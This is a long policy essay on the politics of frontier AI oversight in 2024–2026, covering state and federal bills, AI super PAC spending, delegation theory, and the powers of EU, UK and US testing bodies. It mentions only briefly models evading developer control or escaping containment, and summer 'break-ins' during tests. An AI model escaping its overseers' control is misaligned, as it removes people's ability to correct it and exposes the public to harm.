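| Rule | When | Where companies stood | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | February–September 2024 | OpenAI, Google and Meta against; Anthropic tentatively for it after amendments | Legislature passed it; governor vetoed it |
| Federal moratorium on state AI laws | May–July 2025 | Several of the largest technology companies for it; Anthropic against | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
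| EU code of practice | September 2024–July 2025 | Most large developers signed; Meta refused | Voluntary code backed by binding law |
| California's SB 53 | January–September 2025 | Anthropic for it; trade groups against | Governor signed it |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Public from October 2026 | One company's proposal | Anthropic promised changes; no vote yet |

California's SB 1047 would have made developers of the most expensive models write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. It would also have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. The bill drew plenty of press coverage and split the industry. Both chambers passed it by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, arguing that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. The companies that opposed the bill needed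 to persuade only him, and his state depends heavily on their industry for taxes and jobs. Political scientists call the influence that companies gain from this kind of dependence "structural power", because governments take a company's investment into account whether or not it lobbies.

Newsom then asked a group of experts to advise on frontier AI. Three academics and policy researchers led it, whereas company managers had led the Dutch group. One of the three, Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047 and co-founded an AI start-up. The group's June 2025 report favored transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. SB 53 adopted those ideas but left out SB 1047's liability, audit and shutdown provisions, and Newsom signed it exactly one year after the veto. This looks much like quiet politics, since experts turned a contested question into a technical one and the resulting law was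 milder. But the industry had opposed any state law on frontier models in 2024, and by the end of 2025 it faced one.

The federal moratorium comes closest to what Culpepper would predict. The budget bill that contained it was more than a thousand pages long, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterward that she had voted for the bill without knowing the provision was in it. As people found out, 40 state attorneys general from both parties objected, and 17 Republican governors later asked for its removal, before the Senate voted. Yet the opposition came mostly from officials and advocacy groups, since few voters had heard of the moratorium. Wilson's grid helps explain why these opponents were so effective. The moratorium's supporters saw a benefit to a few companies and a burden spread over everyone, but the provision also had concentrated opponents, because state governments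 stood to lose a power they used.

The defeat did not last. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI laws. The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Fiefia campaigned against AI money and won his race for the state Senate.

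The EU's AI Act left the details of developers' duties to a code of practice. Independent experts chaired the drafting, which drew nearly 1,000 participants. Developers also had their own workshops with the chairs, and two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this gave the companies privileged access. Some requirements grew weaker during drafting. The third draft, for example, moved discrimination from the risks that developers had to assess to a list they could consider. But the final code still required them to assess four risks, including that people could lose control of a model. Meta refused to sign, which suggests that the industry did not simply write the code for itself.

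Anthropic's draft AI safety bill is the clearest case of quiet politics. The company had been showing it to members of Congress confidentially until Politico obtained it and reported on it on October 16, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such danger within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on what they found.

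Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. Evaluators would need no license and would have to meet no standards, and the Commerce Department could never set any. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would therefore compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. To block a model, the department would have to go to a federal court, which would not defer to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, noted that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

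Anthropic's draft would also override state frontier laws, including SB 53. The first version of the bipartisan bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would likewise have preempted state laws, for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. Anthropic's draft would go further by preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

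Anthropic's reasons were not purely commercial. Hashim describes the bill as the work of a company that the executive branch has targeted and that wants protection from arbitrary decisions. Requiring a judge's approval is a normal way to provide that protection. He also thinks the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act's rules on company security and on models that escape containment. Anthropic said the draft reflected proposals it had been making openly to lawmakers since June. But the full text became public only through a leak. Four days later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would change it. Anthropic's head of federal affairs called the wording on preemption "not precise enough".

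Ordinary voters' attention, Culpepper's main variable, stayed low throughout, but the results ranged from a veto in the companies' favor to a 99-to-1 defeat, so something else must explain the difference. In the fights over the moratorium and Anthropic's draft, organized groups that knew the subject read the text and objected at once. Such groups were also active in California in 2024, but the governor had the final word and most of the industry's biggest companies were on the other side.

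### When low attention helps officials

Low salience may also strengthen expert officials, because voters and politicians who do not follow a subject leave it to specialists in ministries as well as in companies. Simstich (2025), in *Policy Design Below the Political Radar*, argues this using a case from Germany, where the government had to design a system that makes producers of single-use plastics responsible for them as waste. On Culpepper's theory, business should have done well because the subject was obscure, but officials used their expertise to promote a different design from the one business wanted. Simstich argues that this happens when officials know the subject and their organization has a strong interest that conflicts with what business wants.

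The two conditions are hard to meet, and frontier AI does not clearly meet them. Plastic waste was not, in Simstich's phrase, "business home turf", whereas the inner workings of a frontier model plainly are. An agency that relies on developers for staff and access to models will find it harder to design rules they oppose. An agency that could run its own tests would be in a better position, so it matters how much expertise the proposed regulators would have.

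If officials gained an advantage over companies, the companies might be the ones to seek publicity. In *Silent Regulators and Noisy Firms*, Onoda and Benoit compared drug regulation in France, Japan and the United Kingdom, using statistics on salience and about 150 interviews. They argue that firms facing an agency that knows more than they do have a reason to raise an issue's salience, while the agency tries to keep it quiet. Once firms had made an issue public, agencies that had been well protected from business in private became more exposed to political interference than agencies that had been less protected.

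This suggests that a strict and competent AI regulator would face public campaigns accusing it of delaying useful products or handing the lead to China. AI companies have the money for such campaigns, and the regulator would have few visible successes to cite in its defense.

### Culpepper's revision

Ten years after his book, Culpepper reconsidered its argument in light of populism in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021). He concluded that quiet politics continued, since populist parties in power also make private deals with business. Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary, for example, put punishing taxes on foreign banks while continuing to cooperate with German car makers. But populists had weakened the sources of business influence by attacking experts, whose authority companies had relied on, and by treating business leaders as part of a hostile elite.

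Business had also become more divided. Culpepper's book had focused on associations that spoke for business as a whole, but he now thought scholars should study individual companies, particularly the technology giants, and how they compete with each other politically. When companies stop cooperating, governments can play them off against one another. After the financial crisis, Britain's large banks each began to look after themselves once it was clear that the country would impose harsh reforms on them.

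He was also more worried about the media. In his theory, press coverage helps the public correct business influence, because politicians respond when they think voters are watching. That works only if people see roughly the same news. When one group never sees another's main news, public attention to an issue no longer limits business influence, and companies may have more freedom even when people argue about politics more than ever.

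All of this applies to AI. Distrust of technology billionaires is common in both parties, and the companies disagree publicly about how much regulation they want. Despite the press coverage, most participants in Engagious's message tests had not heard of the Hugging Face break-in.

### Who paid, and for what

By the 2026 elections, the companies' disagreement had produced two competing networks of super PACs. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), which uses figures from a tracker run by the writer Molly White.

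The super PAC Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) puts the group's funding at $125 million, from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders. Leading the Future passes most of its money to two other super PACs, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans.

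Public First wants stronger safeguards. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, has received $40 million from Anthropic and funds three super PACs, one for each party and one bipartisan. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred its money from being spent on elections, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave Public First $1 million. Nonprofits of this kind do not have to name their donors, so outsiders cannot tell exactly who paid for the advertisements. A donation that a group may not spend on elections can also let it spend more of its other donors' money on them.

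The two networks differ, but less than their rivalry suggests. Both support some safeguards, including for children online. They disagree most about how strict federal rules should be and how far those rules should replace state laws.

By Sledge's count, the networks put $50.7 million into the primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested races in the general election. Early results encouraged Leading the Future. In March, three candidates it had supported won or advanced in Texas and North Carolina, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). Two weeks later, AI and cryptocurrency companies "spent big and lost often" in the Illinois primaries, Fortune (2026) reported. Laurie Buckhout, one of the March winners, lost in North Carolina in November after a group calling for stronger AI regulation spent $612,000 against her.

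Reports on election night often combined AI and cryptocurrency money, which made AI's losses look larger than they were. White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that the two industries had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of the twelve competitive races decided by the next morning, and $28.3 million on the winning side. But more than $64 million of the losses was cryptocurrency money in a single race, the Ohio Senate contest that Sherrod Brown won. Without Ohio, the two industries spent less than $11 million on the losing side.

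### New York and South Carolina

The most expensive fight over AI was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law, so the race was close to a direct vote on oversight. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Estimates of spending in his favor range from about $15 million to $19 million, probably because they count different groups.

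Bores, whom Leading the Future opposed, lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Lasher won with 39% of the vote, pledged to pursue the same agenda on AI and told the two companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Since both leading candidates supported AI safety, voters could not use the election to choose between more oversight and less. Lasher had been the favorite and had $10 million in help from former mayor Michael Bloomberg, so the AI money may have changed little.

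South Carolina's Senate race came closer to a contest between AI money and its critics. Stan reports that two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican, Darline Graham, while White puts the figure at nearly $4.1 million. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Voters who disliked data centers had a clear reason to choose Andrews, and the money gave her something to attack.

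However, a Democrat could have won the South Carolina race even if AI had played no part. Andrews had made affordability central to her campaign, according to Semafor's *'A path to victory'*. Democrats flipped seven Senate seats, including Texas (Mesa, 2026, *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats*). AI groups spent only $81,000 for the Republican in Kansas, who also lost, and White lists only cryptocurrency money in Texas. Republicans lost these normally safe states whether AI groups spent a lot, as in South Carolina, a little, as in Kansas, or apparently nothing, as in Texas, so the South Carolina result is weak evidence that the money did harm.

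### What the advertisements said

Koltai analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns and, like Curi, found that both networks often left out AI. The networks also changed their message to suit the audience. Leading the Future funded one campaign praising a Democrat in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA" and another calling a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". Public First's groups did the same, backing a Democrat and a Republican in different Texas races with opposite messages about Trump. In New York, Think Big attacked Bores over his former employer Palantir's work for the immigration agency ICE. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale had given money to Leading the Future.

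There were exceptions. In February, Public First Action ran an advertisement supporting Senator Marsha Blackburn's bills on children's online safety and a national AI framework, and an allied group praised Senator Pete Ricketts for wanting to restrict foreign adversaries' access to AI chips, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). In Kansas, an advertisement promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it "for their benefit". Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to Leading the Future, had about $50 million available and planned to spend millions promoting data centers, beginning in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin (Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026)). These campaigns mostly concerned children, China and data centers rather than oversight of frontier models.

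The advertisements make more sense if they were really aimed at politicians. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive, told Rogelberg that such spending partly sends a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future signaled that anyone who pushes for AI regulation without the industry's input will become a target, and Public First signaled that it will support such people. An advertisement about immigration can send these signals as well as one about AI, as long as legislators know who paid for it and why.

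Leading the Future could have paid for about 15 campaigns like the one against Bores, at $8.1 million each, in a House with 435 members. A member who only votes for a licensing bill could reasonably ignore the risk of being targeted, but the few members who write such bills could not, and they would expect to gain few votes by taking that risk. If the threat led some of them to work on other issues instead, that would be an example of Bachrach and Baratz's second kind of power, and election results would not show it. Public First's spending reduced the threat, because Bores received much more in support than Leading the Future spent against him.

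White argues that the cryptocurrency industry's influence in Congress has depended on lawmakers' fear of it, and that its threats lose force when it keeps losing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But not all of the money is meant to win the recipient an election. White's tracker, in Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries*, counts more than $207 million from AI industry sources to federal recipients during the 2026 election cycle, including $42 million to Donald Trump, who was not on the ballot.

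### Did attention weaken the companies?

Public attention to data centers did the industry some harm. Governor Shapiro's new guardrails in Pennsylvania came after Stacy Garrity, his Republican challenger, accused him of rolling out the red carpet for developers (Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026)). Companies had an easy time while planners and utility regulators handled data centers, and a much harder time once candidates of both parties began competing to oppose them. This shift, which Culpepper's theory predicts, happened within about a year.

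The case is weaker for frontier oversight. Congress did see stronger proposals after the summer's break-ins, and Anthropic backed away from part of its draft. But Congress has passed none of the bills, and the pressure came more from advocates, researchers and reporters than from voters. The election results add little evidence, since Democrats were winning almost everywhere and a large share of the AI money went to safe seats.

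What would count as a defeat for "the industry" is also unclear. After the election, Public First described the results as a crushing blow to the AI industry's efforts against regulation, although an AI company is one of its largest funders. In Colorado, the Democrat Manny Rutinel unseated a Republican whom Public First's network had spent $600,000 opposing. White counts this as a win for AI money, but notes that the other AI super PACs probably would not.

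The industry's split has probably helped supporters of oversight more than public attention has. When one leading developer says it can comply with a safety law, the others have a harder time claiming that nobody can, and legislators gain a second source of technical advice. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 had this effect in California. But the benefit is limited because rivals can still share an interest. Leading the Future wants a national rulebook that overrides state laws, and Anthropic's draft, though stricter in other ways, would also have overridden state laws on frontier models. Legislators who hear the same request from both sides of the industry could easily mistake it for a neutral compromise.

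The bills also leave much to be decided after a vote, such as who may evaluate a model, what counts as passing, and how much of the results the public sees. Those decisions will be more technical than the bills, and fewer people will follow them.

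## What is handed to expert agencies, and why

Congress cannot decide in a statute whether a model that nobody has built yet will be safe to release, so someone has to decide later. Most proposals would leave that to officials. So far only the European Union has given a public body legal powers designed for this purpose. British and American government scientists also test frontier models, but only because the companies let them. When the US government wanted to restrict two models in June 2026, it had to use an export law.

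### Delegation, advice and self-regulation

Elected politicians delegate when they transfer decisions to an agency they do not direct day by day. Power has been delegated if the experts' decision stands when politicians disagree with it. A central bank uses delegated power when it raises interest rates against the finance minister's wishes. The experts Governor Newsom convened after he vetoed SB 1047 only gave advice, because California's legislature could have ignored them.

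Under self-regulation, companies set the rules or check their own compliance. On September 29, 2026, six American companies signed voluntary safety commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind. The president asked for the accord, but the companies are carrying it out.

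A politician can also keep control of a decision but describe it as technical. *Depoliticisation* (Flinders and Buller, 2006) treats this as a separate tactic from handing power to an agency, since it changes how people see a decision without changing who makes it. Voters who believe a choice follows from the science have less reason to blame anyone for it.

### The chain from voters to officials

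*Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies* (Strøm, 2000) describes representative government as a chain in which voters choose legislators, legislators choose a head of government, the head of government appoints ministers, and ministers direct civil servants. Each link can in principle dismiss the next. In the United States, voters elect Congress and the president separately, so an agency answers to both and can sometimes play one off against the other.

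Control over frontier AI can weaken at several points between voters and agencies. Voters mostly choose legislators for reasons other than AI, so new members of Congress arrive with few instructions about it. Legislators may then pass a vague law, such as one that tells an agency to keep AI "safe", which leaves the agency to decide how safe. The agency may come to share the industry's outlook, or become too cautious because people blame regulators more for disasters than for delays.

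Agencies overseeing AI also depend on developers for access to the models. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would also rely on independent verification organizations. Under either bill, a voter who wanted a dangerous model stopped would depend on Congress, the Commerce Department, a verifier and whatever the developer showed the verifier.

### Why politicians give up decisions

The most obvious reason to delegate decisions to an agency is its expertise. A member of Congress cannot judge whether a model's instructions for growing a virus would work, and has no time to learn. But politicians can take expert advice and still make the decisions themselves, so expertise justifies delegation mainly when there are too many decisions for them to make, or when the decisions must be made too quickly.

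In *Two Logics of Delegation* (2001), Giandomenico Majone, a political scientist who studied European regulation, argued that politicians sometimes delegate for a different reason, which is to make a long-term promise believable. An elected government cannot bind the next one and may be tempted to break its own word. If it hands the decision to people who do not face the same temptation, others can rely on the promise.

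A year before a frontier model is ready, nearly any government will promise to test it strictly. Once the developer has spent billions of dollars on the model and a Chinese rival is about to release its own, the government has a strong reason to let the developer release it. A developer that expects this will spend less on safety beforehand. American policy has also swung back and forth, from President Biden's reporting rules to voluntary review under President Trump.

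Majone's two reasons for delegating call for different kinds of agency. Politicians who delegate to save time and use expertise should be able to correct the agency whenever it departs from their wishes, but an agency they can correct at will is useless for keeping a promise. Many arguments over whether an AI regulator should be independent are really about which of these purposes it serves.

Politicians may also delegate decisions so that somebody else takes the blame. Weaver's *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) argued that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains, so politicians work harder to escape blame than to earn credit. Decisions about releasing models are likely to attract blame either way, because stopping a harmless model angers its customers and allowing a dangerous one could be much worse.

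In 2026 the White House took closer control of the American testing center. The theory that politicians delegate to avoid blame predicts that it would have kept its distance, unless it could direct the experts privately and cite their findings in public.

### When officials should decide

In *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), the economists Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini asked which tasks a society should give to politicians and which to unelected officials. In their model, politicians try to please voters enough to win re-election, while officials try to convince fellow professionals that they are able. Results depend on ability and effort, neither of which outsiders can observe directly.

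A simplified version shows why the kind of task matters. Let s be the standard deviation of ability at the task among the people who might do it, and n the standard deviation of random noise in the results. If ability and noise are normally distributed, a little extra effort improves an official's reputation at the rate s²/(s² + n²) and raises a politician's chance of re-election at the rate 1/√(2π(s² + n²)). Suppose that n is 1, re-election is worth 2 to the politician, and a unit of reputation is worth 1 to the official.

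| Task | Spread of ability (s) | Official's reward for effort | Politician's reward for effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Specialist | 3 | 0.90 | 0.25 |

When ability varies widely, a good result is strong evidence of ability, so an official has much to gain from trying hard. A politician has less to gain, because re-election then depends mostly on ability, which effort cannot change. Alesina and Tabellini conclude that officials are the better choice for technical tasks in which ability matters more than effort, or when it is very uncertain who has the ability.

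Their 2004 working paper also favored officials where politicians are likely to be shortsighted or where powerful interests have a lot at stake. It favored politicians where the public's preferences are uncertain and flexibility is valuable, or where one policy has to fit with others and the losers need compensation. Frontier AI meets conditions on both sides. The testing is highly technical and the companies have enormous stakes, but few people have settled views on how much risk to accept, and that choice affects jobs, defense and trade.

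Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in *Unelected Power* (2018) that legislators should insulate an agency from everyday politics only if they can give it a clear goal whose achievement others can monitor, society's preferences are reasonably settled, and politicians would otherwise struggle to keep their commitment. The agency's tools should also be likely to work, and it should not have to make major choices about who gains and loses or about society's values. The clear goal matters most, because without one the agency has to choose its own goal.

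An inflation target of 2% meets Tucker's standard because anyone can look up the inflation rate. A goal of preventing AI catastrophes does not, because years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence that a regulator is effective. If the risk of a catastrophe is 1 in 100 each year, there is still about a 90% chance that ten years will pass without one. After ten such years, the public could not tell a regulator that had allowed that risk from one that had kept it at 1 in 10,000. Legislators can set goals for the agency's work, such as testing every frontier model before release, but an agency can more easily meet those without making anyone safer.

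### Measuring whether a model can help build a weapon

Judging a model's dangers is the most technical of the main oversight decisions. Evaluators usually want to know a model's "uplift", meaning how much better people do a dangerous task with the model than without it. NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement agency, says the US testing center has published draft guidance on measuring uplift and is taking comments until February 22, 2027.

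Suppose that evaluators give 200 volunteers without laboratory training a harmless task that resembles one step in making a weapon. Half use an AI model and 12 of them succeed, compared with 5 of the 100 who work without it. The difference is 7 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to almost 15 points. So the model may not have helped at all, or it may have nearly quadrupled the success rate.

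A statistician can calculate that interval but cannot say what to do about it. If the law requires proof of danger before the government acts, the developer may release the model. If the law requires proof of safety, the developer must run a larger test. Deciding who bears the burden of proof is a value judgment, and legislators can make it without knowing biology.

Deciding which dangers to measure is also partly a matter of values. The American center's mandate is to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The European list also includes loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, as McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*. American and European scientists could therefore agree on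 every measurement and still report different risks to their governments.

### Setting how much catastrophic risk is acceptable

Experts can estimate the chance of a disaster and how many people it might kill. Suppose they estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model causes a disaster killing one million people, which is an average of 100 deaths a year. Reasonable people disagree about whether this is as bad as a product that reliably kills 100 people every year. If the model would also save 500 lives a year by speeding up medical research, releasing it would save lives on average. But the people at risk may not be the people who benefit, and many of those at risk live in countries with no say in the decision.

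The estimate would be far less certain than this. If experts' figures ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100, the average would range from 1 to 10,000 deaths a year. A regulator would have to choose whose estimate to use, and that choice could easily depend on how cautious it wanted to be.

Under Tucker's principles, the legislature should set the acceptable level of risk, and an agency should determine whether a model meets it. The pending American bills do this only in part. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, so a cabinet member would decide what was acceptable. Hashim and colleagues think the act's limits on capability growth, together with its required levels of human oversight, would in effect let the testing center ban fully automated AI research.

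That would give a technical body a great deal of power. Congress could still vote on whether to ban fully automated research and leave the center to work out how to recognize such research, even if supporters are right that capabilities change too fast for Congress to write the limits itself.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can change this threshold, though the Parliament and the member states can object. The threshold determines which models receive extra scrutiny, but not how much risk is acceptable. Developers that sign the code of practice agree to write their own criteria for acceptable risk, which the Commission can then challenge. So even in Europe, companies make the first decision on the question that depends most on value judgments.

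### Blocking a release

Officials deciding whether to block a model work under time pressure. They have to judge whether the model is dangerous and whether its safeguards will hold, then weigh the danger against the loss to people who would have used it well.

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic about its new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a license before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could access them. Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

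Two weeks later the department let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the department's letter, noting that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". The remaining controls ended after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

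The legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) called this "a significant new application" of the law. Congress had delegated control of exports, and the Commerce Department used that power to decide whether a company could offer a product at all. Congress had never said what danger would justify such a decision, or how an official should weigh that danger against the harm of a shutdown.

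At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told lawmakers that no other department had reviewed the letter beforehand and that none had to. S&P Global (2026) reports that he declined to confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on an evaluation of the risks. When asked whether his own bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to the department's testing center. The Commerce Secretary had signed the letter, but a center that reports to him was responsible for the technical judgment behind it.

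The government can argue that it acted quickly against a danger it took seriously and withdrew the controls in less than three weeks. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". Two Democrats at the hearing, Pramila Jayapal and Gregory Meeks, objected to ad hoc decisions and private letters to single companies.

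### The European Commission and its AI Office

Duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*). In September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

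The AI Office does this work, but it is legally part of the Commission, and the commissioners can overrule its staff. National governments nominate the commissioners, and the European Parliament must approve them and can dismiss them as a group. Companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts, which can cancel or change a fine. The Parliament and the member states can also amend the law. In 2026 they postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 or later, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The postponement did not change the powers over general-purpose models.

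The EU AI Office has few people to enforce the AI Act. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put its evaluation unit at 36 staff in July, and McNeil reported three days later that the office was adding 38 people. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, a report by the research group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office still began quickly. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 and asked extra questions of companies whose models pose systemic risk.

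The AI Act may not cover the incidents that made enforcement urgent. After the summer's break-ins, the AI Office began looking into OpenAI and Anthropic, but lawyers dispute whether the Act applies (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and the break-ins happened during tests. If the exemption applies, the Commission can recall a model from European customers but has much less power over what that model does inside its developer's offices.

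### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the best-funded testing bodies, but no law gives it powers over developers. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and tests models that developers agree to share. If it found a dangerous capability, it could tell the developer and warn ministers, but it could not stop the release. In the terms used above, it gives advice. Ministers can overrule the institute and could reorganize it without asking Parliament.

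Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, and a parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September 2026. The government wants international principles first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an agreement on human control of AI. The practical argument for this order is that the largest developers are American and might respond to a British law by releasing models in Britain later or not at all. Waiting also means that the institute will probably depend on the developers' goodwill for at least another year.

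### The US testing center

The American center, part of NIST in the Commerce Department, began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. The Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* explains that in September 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

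The center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that in April the Commerce Department hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned a few months later, and the head of NIST has been filling in. The center also stopped publishing its reports on how safely models perform, and in August Congress began asking why. It still issues general guidance, such as the draft on uplift.

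Control of the center has moved toward the president. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior staff would move to the White House and answer to Trump's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. Critics worry that political appointees will soften findings that embarrass the industry, while others argue that a center closer to the president could gain influence and money. Both could happen, but a center that gained influence this way would find it hard to keep a promise that the president wanted to break.

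The center's mandate also conflicts with Tucker's demand for a clear goal. The center is supposed to evaluate American models for national security risks, serve as industry's main point of contact in government, and guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. An official who finds a serious flaw in an American model has to decide which of these jobs comes first.

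Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), not the center, decides which models the government should examine, using classified tests of a model's hacking abilities. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing a model with trusted partners. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that its section on this process does not authorize mandatory licensing. The White House finalized the framework in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Secrecy is easy to defend for hacking methods but harder to defend for the threshold, because choosing how dangerous a model must be before the government examines it is a value judgment.

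### Where the law ends and consent begins

| | European Commission and AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | US testing center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | AI Act | Ministers' decision | Commerce Department's decision |
| Access to models | Can demand it | By agreement | By agreement |
| Power to fine or block | Yes | No | No, though the Commerce Secretary has used export law |
| Known resources | 36 evaluation staff in July 2026, with 38 more people joining the office | About $80 million a year | $10 million a year |
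| Who can overrule it | Commissioners and EU courts | Ministers | Commerce Secretary and White House |

In June, a House committee approved a bill that would give the American center a basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would make the center harder to abolish but would not by itself require companies to submit to testing. State laws such as California's SB 53 bind developers on some points, but SB 53 leaves release decisions to the companies.

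Companies' consent is also not entirely free. Kessler told the House hearing that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary path. The events of June 2026 give developers a strong reason to cooperate. This pressure may give the government much of what a licensing law would, but companies have no published standard to meet, and Congress has not voted on one.

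The accord of September 2026 shifts more of the work to companies. Its six signatories agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). Outside auditors can find problems that a company's own staff miss or prefer not to mention. But the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) notes that claims about AI safety already rest on tests by developers or by assessors they select, and the companies will choose these auditors too. As of November, the administration had not explained how it would check whether companies kept their promises.

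## Whether frontier AI should be kept out of party politics

Supporters of strict oversight disagree about whether frontier AI should become an electoral issue. *Preventing AI safety politicization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that if one party came to oppose safety measures completely, there would be little long-term hope of averting the dangers. Those who want it to become an electoral issue expect that rules nobody votes on will end up suiting the companies.

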